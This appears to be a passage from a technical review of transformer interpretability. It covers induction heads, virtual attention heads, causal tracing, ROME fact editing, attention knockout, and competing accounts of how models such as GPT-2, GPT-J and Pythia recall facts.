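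Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a comment published with the paper, describes a stricter check on two-layer models. His group replaced the previous-token head's attention with perfect attention to the previous token, which recovered 99% of the accuracy lost by removing the head. They then restricted the induction head's attention to the first token and exact one-token matches, which recovered about 65%. Including two-token matches recovered another 10%, so the induction head does something more than exact matching.

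Previous-token heads also come before induction heads in a newer architecture, latent attention, which computes keys and values from one compressed vector. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) studied a small model of this kind and found previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5 and all five induction heads in layer 12. The paper suggests that the shared compression pushes induction heads into the same layer, but it tested only this one model, on 50 short passages.

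### Copying a fact and recalling one

If a prompt reads "The Eiffel Tower is in France. The Eiffel Tower is in", an induction head at the last "in" can supply "France" even if the model has learned nothing about the tower. If the first sentence had ended in "Rome", the head would promote "Rome" instead. The head applies the same rule to any pair of tokens, so its weights need not contain the fact.

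This rule can also produce errors. In the Harry Potter passage, "Dursley" follows the first two uses of "Mrs". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* found that once induction heads had formed, models became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because they predicted "Dursley" again.

If the prompt is only "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", an induction head finds no earlier match to copy from, so it attends to the first token and writes almost nothing to the residual stream. The model has to recall the answer, which requires parameters specific to this fact, whereas a single copying matrix can copy any fact stated in the prompt. Experiments on recall therefore need prompts that do not already contain the answer.

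The two processes may still share some components. If the prompt also contains "Big Ben is in London", a head that matches on "is in" finds both "France" and "London", so the head needs a key that depends on the whole subject. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that handle whole names in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Their prompts contained random tokens, then a name such as "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing", and then the same random tokens again. They copied the output of one head at a time from this prompt into one with a scrambled first half. Some heads raised the probability of "ax", two tokens ahead, which suggests that they carry the whole name.

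These "concept" induction heads tend to attend to the last token of a name, while ordinary induction heads attend to the next token to copy. When Feucht and colleagues disabled the concept heads in Llama-2-7b, accuracy fell on translation, synonyms and antonyms but not on verbatim copying. Disabling the ordinary induction heads stopped the model from copying nonsense. With 32 of them disabled, it paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated word for word. The results for Pythia were less clear.

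Attention heads can read a whole name from its last token, which factual recall also requires. However, these experiments tested copying and translation within a prompt, so they do not establish that the same heads retrieve facts from the weights.

### Virtual attention heads

When heads compose through their values, the pair acts like a single extra head. Let $h_1$ be the earlier head and $h_2$ the later one. With both attention patterns fixed, the information that passes through both of them is

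$$\left( A^{h_2} A^{h_1} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \right) x$$

Elhage and colleagues call this combination of two heads a virtual attention head, with its own attention pattern, $A^{h_2} A^{h_1}$, and its own OV matrix. For example, two previous-token heads in successive layers make a virtual head that attends two tokens back. A head that finds the subject of a clause could also combine with one that finds the previous clause.

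Two layers of 12 heads have 24 ordinary heads and 144 possible virtual heads, each pairing a head from the first layer with one from the second. Twelve such layers have 144 ordinary heads and 9,504 possible pairs, before counting chains of three or more. Each ordinary head has to use one attention pattern for everything it moves, so virtual heads could be an efficient way to do small jobs, such as checking whether a text is in the past tense.

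Elhage and colleagues first set virtual heads aside because they saw no significant V-composition in the two-layer model. They then checked whether the virtual heads might matter in total, even if each one contributed little. One can't switch off a virtual head directly, since it exists only as a term in the expanded equation, so they ran the model several times on the same text:

1. They ran it normally and recorded every attention pattern.
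2. They ran it again with those patterns fixed. Each head computed its output, but the researchers saved that output and added zero to the residual stream. The prediction then depended only on the current token.
3. They ran it with the saved outputs added. These came from heads that had read only the original token vectors, so this run included every single head but no virtual ones. They also saved the new outputs, which the heads computed after reading the stream with the earlier outputs in it.
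4. They used the new outputs in another run, which brought in pairs of heads.

The value of each added set of paths is the change in loss (the model's average prediction error) from one run to the next. Pairs of heads reduced the loss only slightly. Most of the benefit of attention came from single heads, especially those in the second layer. This is better evidence against virtual heads than the faulty diagram, because the method does not use the norm ratios.

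The experiment doesn't test Q- or K-composition, because the fixed attention patterns already include their effects. The induction heads in this model depend on K-composition. Elhage and colleagues expect virtual heads to matter more in larger models. An average over ordinary text could also hide a path that matters only for rare facts.

### Composition in a factual prompt

In "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the relation can reach the query at "of" through Q-composition. An early head could copy information from "country" to "of", where a later head uses it to compute its query. This could make heads that help retrieve countries attend more strongly to "Tower".

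Earlier layers can change the keys and values at "Tower". If an earlier head attends from "Tower" to "Eiffel", a later head can use the changed key to distinguish the landmark from other towers (K-composition) and the changed value to carry information about "Eiffel" to "of" (V-composition). If the attention weight is 0.5 from "Tower" to "Eiffel" and 0.8 from "of" to "Tower", the two heads form a virtual head that connects "of" to "Eiffel" with a weight of $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$.

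V-composition alone is not enough to look up facts about names, because each token in the name contributes separately. Consider four invented athletes. Anna Reed and Mark Cole play tennis, while Anna Cole and Mark Reed play golf. Let $d$ be the logit of "tennis" minus the logit of "golf". If the attention weights are the same for all four, $d$ is a sum of one amount for the first name and one for the surname, plus a constant, so

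$$d(\text{Anna Reed}) + d(\text{Mark Cole}) = d(\text{Anna Cole}) + d(\text{Mark Reed})$$

The left side has to be positive and the right side negative, which is impossible. The model needs something that responds to a particular combination of names.

Attention weights can provide some of this, since a score depends on both the query and the key. A head at "Reed" could attend to "Anna" more than to "Mark" and so write something different for each person. An MLP neuron can do it more directly if it activates only when the vector contains both names. This is a reason to expect MLP layers to matter at the last subject token, although the algebra doesn't show that trained models use them this way.

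### What the theory leaves out

Elhage and colleagues analyzed models without MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Their method doesn't fully cover even the remaining third, because many attention heads read the output of MLP layers. Once information passes through an MLP, its effect no longer splits into a sum with one term per source token, and the paths can't be multiplied out as they can for attention.

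MLPs make it hard to trace how heads work together, even in small models. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) studied a model trained on a symbolic reasoning task and traced K-composition between its first two layers. In later layers, heads could also affect each other through MLPs, which made the same analysis intractable. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defined induction heads by their behaviour because they could not be identified from the weights in models with MLPs.

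A smaller problem is that layer normalisation rescales paths through different layers differently, so researchers can't easily compare, say, the importance of two virtual heads made from heads in different layers.

The theory also treats single heads as its units, despite the evidence for attention head superposition described earlier. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) estimates that about 25% of its learned attention units span several heads. Units may also span layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one set of features on the values of heads in layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model, and compared it with separate sets for each layer. The joint set needed roughly half as many active features for the same error. If one operation can involve heads in both layers, a norm ratio for two heads may capture only part of it.

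Learned features may be better units of analysis than heads. In a 2025 Anthropic update, Chris Olah describes induction in terms of features. A previous-token head turns a feature X into the feature "the previous token was X", and an induction head at a token with feature X attends to tokens with that new feature. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use interactions between features to explain attention patterns in real models, as a later section describes.

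For factual recall in GPT-2 or GPT-J, researchers can therefore use the framework to list the possible routes from "Tower" to "of", but they can't tell from the weights which ones the model uses. They had to intervene on running models instead, which doesn't require an algebraic description of the MLP layers. For example, they used attention knockout between "of" and "Tower" and measured how far the probability of "France" fell.

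## The view that the last token queries an enriched subject

Geva and colleagues argue that early layers enrich the subject's vector with facts, and that the last token then queries it for the answer. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes a similar sequence as the "canonical picture" of recall. The evidence for this view begins with a slightly older method that locates the vectors that matter for a fact.

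### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing and applied it mainly to GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the model reads the intact prompt, and the researchers save the vector at every token and layer.
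2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. This removes much of the information about the Space Needle, and "Seattle" becomes less probable.
3. In the restored run, they add noise again but put back the clean vector at one token and one layer. The later layers then compute as usual.

If the probability of "Seattle" is $P$ in the clean run, $P_*$ in the corrupted run and $P_{*,h}$ after restoring the vector $h$, then

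$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

The researchers repeat the third run for every vector. A large indirect effect means that one clean vector restores much of the answer's probability, even though the subject's embeddings are still noisy.

They tested 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, assigning the right word an average probability of 27%. The noise lowered this average by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring vectors at the last token in the final layers recovered much of the lost probability, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there. The new finding was a second site where restoration helped, at the last subject token in the middle layers. Restoring only the layer-15 vector there recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss.

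Meng and colleagues separated the effects of MLP layers and attention by restoring each component's outputs instead of whole vectors. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token, where restoring attention outputs in a window around layer 32 recovered about 8 points.

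A clean vector in a low layer could restore the answer by itself or by giving later MLP layers a clean input. To find out which, the researchers restored the vector but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Vectors in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers mostly kept it. The low-layer vectors therefore restore the answer through the MLP layers above them. Freezing attention outputs in the same way did not produce this difference between layers.

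Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recognise the subject and add memorised properties to the vector at its last token, and that attention in higher layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. They found the same two sites in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although early attention at the last subject token seemed more important in these models than in GPT-2. Later work on newer models produced similar results. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found both sites in every language model it tested, and *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found a substantial role for early attention in two Qwen-based models.

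### Problems with tracing and editing

Causal tracing measures changes in probability, but components add to logits. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and suppresses them elsewhere. For example, raising the answer's logit by 2 relative to all other words lifts its probability from 1% to about 7%, but from 30% to about 76%. If the answer starts at 1%, two vectors that each add 2 would look unimportant when researchers restored them one at a time, although restoring both would raise the probability to about 36%.

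The noise is another concern, because noisy embeddings don't correspond to any real word. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) therefore uses 145 pairs of factual prompts to compare adding noise with swapping in another real subject. The second subject has its own correct answer, so swapping also lets researchers measure the difference between the two answers' logits. Meng and colleagues tried several kinds of noise and considered their results robust, but the noise had to be strong. When its spread only matched that of the embeddings, the answers barely changed, so there was little effect to trace.

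Individual prompts can also differ from the average. In a prompt about the company behind Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". In another, the model answered with low confidence that someone plays the piano, and no group of MLP layers at the name's tokens was decisive. The model seemed to rely on the word "performing" in the prompt, which suggests that the answer was an educated guess.

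Meng and colleagues then tried to confirm their conclusion by editing facts. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one matrix $W$ in one MLP layer, which turns the activations of the layer's neurons into its output. Let $k$ be the activations at the last subject token for "Space Needle", and let $v$ be an output that makes the model place the tower in Paris. The new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^T k}$$

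Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. The matrix $C$ summarises the layer's activations on Wikipedia text and minimises the disturbance to other stored associations. Edits carried over best to rephrased prompts when the researchers made them at the last subject token in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. Since this was close to the site found by tracing, they took the result as evidence that the facts are stored there.

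Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing and editing agree on individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at several layers. Layer choice explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding trace strength raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual layer for editing GPT-J, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). Edits also worked well at every layer they tried except the last.

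A successful edit shows that a layer can supply a fact after the edit, but it doesn't show that the layer supplied the original fact, because the new output may override the old one. This undermines the editing evidence but not the tracing results, and Hase and colleagues still consider tracing a reasonable way to locate information. However, their traces varied between facts, and many peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that the editing methods usually change.

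### How early layers put a name together

An MLP layer can recognise "Michael Jordan" at the token "Jordan" only if attention has already moved information about "Michael" there. In *Fact Finding*, a 2023 series of posts, a Google DeepMind team examined this step in Pythia 2.8B. For each of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, they gave the model one worked example about golf and then asked for the athlete's sport.

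They started by looking for the components that directly affect the prediction. For each attention head and MLP layer, they replaced its output at the last token with its output from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, changing only the direct path from that component to the logits. Only a few components had a meaningful effect. One of the most important was L16H20 (head 20 in layer 16), which mostly attends to the last token of the athlete's name.

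The head's weights can serve as a classifier. With $x$ for the vector at the last name token and $u_w$ for the output vector of a sport $w$, the score for that sport is

$$u_w \cdot W_{OV}\, x$$

When the researchers replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with this classifier, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. Because the classifier comes from the model's own weights, it can't have learned the answers from a separate set of examples, as a trained probe might. So the sport must already be present at the end of the name, in a form this head can read.

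L16H20 also takes part in V-composition, which Elhage and colleagues found contributed little in their two-layer model. At the final name token, the head attends to that same token and writes the sport there. The next five most important heads get much of their effect by reading this output and copying it to the end of the prompt.

The classifier identified the sport with about 90% accuracy by layer 6, and its accuracy levelled off around layer 8. Accuracy dropped only slightly when the researchers removed the golf example and gave the model the name alone, so the model looks up the sport even when the text doesn't mention sports. This agrees with the earlier argument about word order.

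The team then replaced each attention head's output at the name with its average, from layer 2 onwards, which also had only a small effect. With both simplifications, accuracy was 85% when they read the sport at layer 6 and reached 94% when they included more layers. The lookup therefore needs little more than two attention layers (0 and 1) to combine the parts of the name, followed by MLP layers.

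For names of two tokens, the researchers could simplify the first stage even further, to a sum of one vector per token:

$$x = a_{\text{first}} + b_{\text{last}} + c$$

Here $a_{\text{first}}$ depends only on the first name, $b_{\text{last}}$ only on the surname, and $c$ is a constant. This reduced accuracy modestly. As the example of the four invented athletes showed, such a sum can't assign sports correctly to every combination of names, so the MLP layers must compute the part that depends on the combination. This is more specific evidence for their role than causal tracing gives.

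The study covers only one model and one attribute with three possible values, so it doesn't show that the model loads every kind of fact in the same way. Its choice of athletes could also matter. If the model had guessed the sports of 1,000 unfamiliar athletes, it would have been right about 333 times, and a filter for correct answers would have kept those athletes. To reduce this problem, the team required the model to give the right sport a probability of more than 50%.

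### Blocking attention to the subject

Causal tracing locates information, but Geva and colleagues wanted to know when that information moves to the last token. They used prompts from CounterFact, a dataset Meng and colleagues built for testing edits, and kept only those the model answered correctly, which left 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. In one example, "Beats Music is owned by", the answer is "Apple". They counted every token outside the subject as part of the relation.

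Their main method is attention knockout. To stop token $r$ from attending to token $c$ in layer $\ell+1$, they set

$$M_{rc}^{\ell+1,\,j} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } j$$

where $M$ is the mask that normally hides later tokens. The intervention leaves the vectors at both tokens unchanged and only prevents direct transfer between them. They applied it to windows of 9 neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J, in both cases a little under a fifth of the model's depth.

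Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens reduced the probability by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information from the relation therefore seems to reach the last token first. One would expect this order if the last token uses the relation to query the subject, but a model that simply added up separate contributions could process them in the same order.

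In GPT-2, most of the important information came from the end of the subject's name. When the prompt's last token could attend to only one of the subject's tokens, the prediction usually stayed intact if that was the subject's last token, but its probability typically fell by 50–100% if it was an earlier one. This fits the tracing results, despite exceptions such as "Windows".

The 60% figure is probably too high because it includes an effect that has little to do with facts. In many prompts, the subject includes the first token, and blocking attention to that token substantially reduces the probability of the answer, whatever the token is. Attention heads use the first token as a default position, and without it they may write information that they would normally leave out.

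When Geva and colleagues left the first token visible, blocking the subject reduced the probability by up to 40%. The effect of blocking the relation in layers 5–20 of GPT-J shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The two peaks still appeared in the same order. The lower figures seem fairer, though they may slightly understate the subject's role in prompts that begin with it.

Knockout can also miss information that takes another route. If researchers block "of" from attending to "Tower" in layers 20–28, information may already have reached "of" in layer 15. It may also have moved from "Tower" to "country", which "of" can still attend to. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this leakage and block attention across several layers at a time to reduce it. Leakage would usually make a drop in probability smaller, so it doesn't explain the large drops they found, but it makes a small drop weak evidence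 against a transfer.

Wider windows make the timing less precise. The pattern was broadly the same for windows of 1 to 21 layers, with larger drops for wider windows. The main exception was that blocking the relation in a single layer of GPT-2 had no noticeable effect, perhaps because relation information moves over several layers. The order of the two stages is therefore better established than the exact layers where they occur.

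### How the subject's vector fills with attributes

Geva and colleagues used vocabulary projection to identify what the subject's vector contains when the last token reads it, because knockout doesn't show this. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top words at layer 25 of GPT-2 included "Jr", "Sr" and "era", which could fit many people. By layer 35 they included "hockey", "NHL", "Rangers" and "Oilers".

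To measure this across many subjects, the researchers collected Wikipedia paragraphs that contain the subject's exact name and removed common words and very short tokens. This gave a set $A_s$ of about 1,150 candidate attributes per subject for GPT-2 and slightly fewer for GPT-J. They then took the set $T$ of the 50 highest-scoring tokens in a projection and calculated

$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T \cap A_s|}{|T|}$$

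A random set of 50 tokens from the whole vocabulary would score about 2%. The score at the last subject token rose through the layers to nearly 50%, and in the middle and upper layers it was much higher than at the other positions examined. The average of the subject's token embeddings scored only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J.

The measure counts any uncommon word in the retrieved paragraphs as an attribute, so it includes general associations with hockey as well as facts about Messier. His top words also included "Leafs" and "Islanders", teams he never played for. A rate of 50% therefore means that the vector is rich in relevant words, but it isn't a count of correct facts.

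To find out which components add these words, Geva and colleagues set the outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token. They did this separately for MLP and attention layers, then measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2. Removing the early MLP layers reduced the rate by about 88%, while removing attention reduced it by less than 30%. The results were similar in GPT-J.

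Zeroing ten layers at once is a drastic intervention, and part of the drop might come from pushing the vector into an unusual state. The attention result is a useful comparison, but MLP and attention outputs may differ in size. The *Fact Finding* experiments are reassuring because they removed attention more gently, by substituting average outputs, and measured accuracy on a specific fact. In those experiments, too, the MLP layers did most of the lookup.

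The two studies of GPT-2 differ somewhat on which layers matter. Causal tracing pointed to the middle MLP layers, while Geva and colleagues emphasise the early ones. The methods measure different things. Tracing tests whether a clean vector can restore one answer, while the attributes rate covers many words that may be irrelevant to the question. Both use windows of ten layers, so neither can assign a fact to a single layer.

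Since vocabulary projection works poorly in early layers, the attributes rate could rise partly because the vectors become easier to project. Geva and colleagues reply that the rate is low for embeddings and continues to rise in the last few layers, where projection works better. This is a reasonable defence of the overall trend, but it doesn't establish when a fact first appears. In Pythia, the classifier built from L16H20 could identify an athlete's sport in early layers, which suggests that a fact can be in a form that a head can use before it shows up in a direct projection.

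### How attention extracts the answer

The subject's vector contains many attributes, but the prompt asks for one. To find where the model selects it, Geva and colleagues projected the update that attention adds to the last token in each layer. With $a_N^{\ell}$ for the update in layer $\ell$, its top word is

$$t' = \arg\max_w \; u_w \cdot a_N^{\ell}$$

They call it an extraction event when this word matches the model's final prediction. In GPT-2, attention produced at least one extraction event for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. In GPT-J, the figures were 76.7% and 41%. The events usually occurred in the upper layers, where blocking attention to the subject also harmed the model's predictions most.

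A repeat of the test limited what the last token could attend to. The table gives the percentage of prompts in which attention produced at least one extraction event.

| Tokens blocked | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 76.7 |
| Last subject token | 37.7 | 41.1 |
| All subject tokens | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| All other tokens, including the last token itself | 31.5 | 45.6 |
| All except the last subject token and the last token | 44.4 | 34.8 |
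| All except the first token | 0 | 0 |

Extraction depends on both the subject and the rest of the prompt, as the query account predicts. When the last token can attend only to itself and the last subject token, GPT-2's extraction rate is still about two thirds of its usual level. Geva and colleagues take this as evidence that the critical information is at these two positions. GPT-J's rate falls to less than half of its usual level, so the account fits that model less well.

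Even with the whole subject blocked, attention still extracts the answer for about 30% of prompts. Some information about the subject may have reached the last token through the relation tokens. The relation alone may also suggest a common answer, such as "English" for a question about someone's language. Hochman and colleagues note that when the relation comes after the subject, enrichment and extraction may also happen at the relation tokens and the last token.

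Geva and colleagues studied extraction events, which are defined as cases where the answer ranks first in attention's update. In the subject's vector, the answer's average rank at these events was 999.5, so attention must do more than copy the subject's most prominent word. The average may not reflect the typical case, since a few very large values could raise it considerably. Even a rank near 1,000 is within the top 2% of a 50,000-word vocabulary, so the answer was already fairly prominent.

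The researchers also tested whether extraction needs the enrichment stage. They made attention in later layers use the subject's vectors from the embeddings or from layers 1, 5, 10 or 20. This reduced the extraction rate by up to 50%. Using early vectors for the other tokens had a weaker effect, which suggests that the model prepares the relation much earlier than it prepares the subject.

However, much of the improvement came from the first layer. For the tokens outside the subject, extraction succeeded on 5% of prompts with raw embeddings and 59% with vectors from layer 1. Extraction may therefore depend partly on the first layer putting vectors into a suitable format. If so, the results for raw embeddings may overstate the importance of stored facts, and the comparisons with later layers are more informative.

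A separate gradient analysis is consistent with the proposed timing. Geva and colleagues multiplied each token's vector by the gradient of the answer's logit, which approximates how much that vector contributes to the prediction. The subject remained relevant until about two thirds of the way through the model. The relation was relevant mainly in the first few layers, after which the last token became increasingly important.

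### Mappings in the weights of attention heads

Attention could select the answer from the subject's vector or supply part of the association itself. To look for associations in the weights of a head, Geva and colleagues calculated

$$G = E^T W_{VO}\, E$$

where $E$ holds the token embeddings. This is the same idea as the matrix $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ from the one-layer model, with source tokens in the rows instead of the columns. For one head in GPT-2, the row for "iPod" has "Apple" among its top words.

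For each extraction event, they checked whether the answer was among the ten highest entries in the row for any of the subject's tokens. They found a head with such a mapping for 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24–45. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least 10% of prompts, and their strongest mappings included hundreds of associations, such as "Helsinki" with "Finnish" and "Chicago" with "Illinois".

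Chance is unlikely to explain these matches. A randomly chosen word has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being among the top ten in a vocabulary of 50,000, so 100 comparisons would produce at least one match only about 2% of the time. But common answers could match more often than random words, and Geva and colleagues give no baseline that accounts for this.

Mappings from single tokens can't capture facts that depend on a full name. For the theologian Philippus van Limborch, one attention head maps "van" to "Dutch", "Netherlands" and "Amsterdam". That association would help with many Dutch names and isn't a fact about van Limborch in particular. The mapping from "iPod" to "Apple" is a better example of a stored fact, because the token "iPod" identifies the product.

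The test can also miss associations, since real heads read enriched vectors instead of token embeddings. A head might turn the vector for "Michael Jordan" into "basketball" even if the rows for "Michael" and "Jordan" contain nothing about sport. It would then be unclear how much of the association is in the head and how much came from earlier MLP layers. The matrix therefore supports the claim that heads contain some useful associations, but it doesn't measure how much of recall depends on them.

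### Prompts without an extraction event

Attention produced no extraction event for 31.8% of prompts in GPT-2 and 23.3% in GPT-J, even though the models answered all of these prompts correctly. MLP layers may supply the answer in some of these cases. In others, the test may be too strict, because it requires the answer to be the top word in a single layer's update.

Suppose three attention layers each add 2 to the logit of "France". The first also adds 3 to "Paris", the second 3 to "Italy" and the third 3 to "Spain". "France" is not the top word in any update, so the test detects no extraction event. But in total, "France" gets 6 and each of the others gets 3.

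The test is too lenient in another respect. An update's top word doesn't depend on the update's size, so a layer that adds almost nothing can still produce an extraction event, and a layer can produce one without affecting the final answer. The 68.2% is therefore the share of prompts where attention writes something that points towards the answer. The share where attention causes the model to give that answer could be higher or lower.

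Geva and colleagues studied only correct predictions, which further limits their conclusions. Their results don't show whether wrong answers come from a subject vector that lacks the fact or from a failure to extract it. Correct answers can also be guesses, as the example with "performing" suggests. A model that infers someone's language from a surname may use a different process from one that has memorised the language, but both count as recall in these experiments.

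The evidence for enrichment is stronger than the evidence for a single extraction step. Experiments on several models found that MLP layers add information about the subject at the end of its name, and that blocking attention to the subject makes the correct answer less likely. One explanation of the next step is that the last token's query selects the answer from this information. Chughtai and colleagues propose instead that the model usually reaches the answer by adding up several contributions, as it does with "France" in the example above.

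## The view that many components each add part of the answer

Chughtai and colleagues accept that early layers enrich the subject's vector, but argue that the model then adds up separate contributions instead of selecting the answer in one step.

### What counts as additive

They call a model's answer additive if it meets three conditions:

1. Several components each add directly and independently to the logit of the correct answer.
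2. These components differ in kind, so they favour clearly different sets of words.
3. Their outputs reinforce each other on the correct answer, even if it isn't the top word for any one of them.

They measure each logit relative to the average over the vocabulary, so a component that raises every word equally gets no credit.

The paper illustrates the idea with a model that outputs "true" if a number is divisible by 6 and "false" otherwise. One circuit adds 1 to the logit of "true" for multiples of 2, another adds 1 for multiples of 3, and the logit of "false" is always 1.5. The logit of "true" is 2 for 12 but only 1 for 8 or 9, so the model outputs "true" only for 12, even though neither circuit tests for divisibility by 6. A model that had memorised the multiples of 6 would give the same answers without being additive.

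In a factual recall example with invented numbers, a model chooses between four words to follow "The Colosseum is in the country of". One head adds 2 to the score of each word that fits the subject, and another adds 2 to the score of each word that fits the relation.

| | Italy | Rome | Spain | France | Probability of "Italy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head alone | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 44% |
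| Relation head alone | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 32% |
| Both heads | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 71% |

The last figure is $e^4 / (e^4 + 3e^2)$. With both heads, "Italy" leads each rival by 2. A second copy of the subject head would instead raise "Italy" and "Rome" to 4 each, leaving "Italy" just below 50%, so the components have to differ in kind.

### The prompts and the two sets of attributes

The main experiments use Pythia-2.8b. For each prompt with subject $s$ and relation $r$, the researchers listed two sets of attributes:

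$$S = \{a' : (s, r', a') \text{ is a fact for some relation } r'\}$$

$$R = \{a' : (s', r, a') \text{ is a fact for some subject } s'\}$$

The correct answer belongs to both $S$ and $R$. For the subject "Colosseum" and the relation "is in the country of", $S$ contains "Rome" and $R$ contains "Egypt". GPT-4 drafted the lists and the researchers edited them by hand.

The paper uses its own prompts because existing datasets contained too many facts with more than one acceptable answer. It reports 106 prompts for ten relations, although its counts for the individual relations add up to 93. A prompt counts as correct if the right attribute has one of the ten highest logits. This standard is lenient, but the right attribute usually ranks first.

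The answers ranked just below the correct one fit the additive account. After the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" ranks first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. After the same prompt about the Eiffel Tower, "Belgium" and "Paris" follow "France". The pattern is weaker for "England has the capital city of", where no other capital on the researchers' list ranks higher than 36th.

### Attribution by source token

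A head's direct effect on a logit is a sum with one term per source token. Chughtai and colleagues group the terms for the correct attribute's logit into two parts, one from the subject's tokens and one from the relation's, and average each part over all prompts with the same relation. They call the head a subject head for that relation if the subject part is more than ten times the relation part, and a relation head if the reverse holds. Any other important head is a mixed head. Among the ten heads with the largest effects on each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed heads.

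The researchers acknowledge that the threshold of ten is somewhat arbitrary. They class L26H8 as mixed, but on the Eiffel Tower prompt it adds about 1.8 to "France" from the subject's tokens and only 0.09 from the relation's tokens.

### Subject heads

Subject heads attend from the last token to the subject and write much the same attributes regardless of which relation the prompt specifies. L22H17, which promotes "basketball", attends strongly to Michael Jordan across many relations. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", subject heads still promote "basketball". The paper calls this misfiring. L16H20, which served as a classifier in the *Fact Finding* posts, is another subject head for sports.

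The researchers tested what such heads can write by applying their OV circuits to the subject's enriched vector, as if each head gave it full attention. L17H2 returns "Italy", "Rome" and "Roman" for the Colosseum, and "USA" and "Chicago" for Michael Jordan. L17H17 also promotes countries, but for Michael Jordan it returns "Jordan" and "Nile", so it seems to respond to the country with his surname. L21H9 returns the sport of many athletes and "fight" for the Colosseum, but on a wider set of prompts its top words include beer and guns. A head's speciality therefore doesn't correspond exactly to any one relation.

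The attention weights of some subject heads depend on the relation. For example, L17H2 attends more to the subject when the answer should be a country or a city. This is Q-composition, which selective querying requires, but Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of cases, all involving countries.

### Relation heads

Relation heads attend to the relation and promote many attributes that fit it. L13H31 does this for both sports and countries. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, the most important relation head ranks "territory" first, "countries" third and "France" eleventh. On "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the top words are "games" and "roles", and "basketball" is 31st.

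These lists resemble the output of a copying head, which raises the scores of words similar to the one it attends to. A relation head may therefore need little factual knowledge. If the output vectors of "France" and "Niger" both lie near that of "country", raising the score of "country" also raises theirs.

To test whether relation heads depend on the subject, the researchers took pairs of prompts with the same relation and different subjects. They replaced the outputs of the top five relation heads on one prompt with the same heads' outputs on the other. On average, the model did not become worse at naming an athlete's sport, as it should have if the heads carried information about that particular athlete. For countries, the log-probability of the correct answer did not fall, but the logit difference between the two subjects' answers shrank slightly.

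This test also covers indirect effects, because later layers respond to the replaced outputs. But it compares averages, so changes on individual prompts may partly cancel out. For instance, the replacement tended to help when the answer's original probability was low, which the researchers tentatively attribute to some signal of confidence.

### Mixed heads and MLP layers

A mixed head contributes from both the subject and the relation. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, L23H22 adds 1.23 to "French" and 1.18 to "France" from the subject's tokens. From the relation's tokens, it adds 0.31 to "French" and 0.42 to "France". In total, "France" gets about 1.59 and "French" about 1.53, so the relation's contribution moves "France" ahead of "French".

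The MLP layers at the last token mostly raise the scores of attributes that fit the relation. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, their combined top words are "Niger", "Burk" (the start of Burkina Faso) and "Georgia", and "France" isn't among the top 50. When the researchers swapped the MLP outputs between athletes, average performance on sports prompts again didn't fall. For some other relations, the MLP layers do have an indirect effect that depends on the subject, but the paper doesn't explain this effect.

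Excluding several components that lower the correct answer's logit, MLP layers supply 30% of that logit across the dataset, mixed heads 27%, relation heads 24% and subject heads 18%. These shares don't measure how much each group helps the model choose between countries. The MLP layers raise the correct country's logit less than other countries' logits, so they raise "France" relative to "Paris" but narrow its lead over "Niger".

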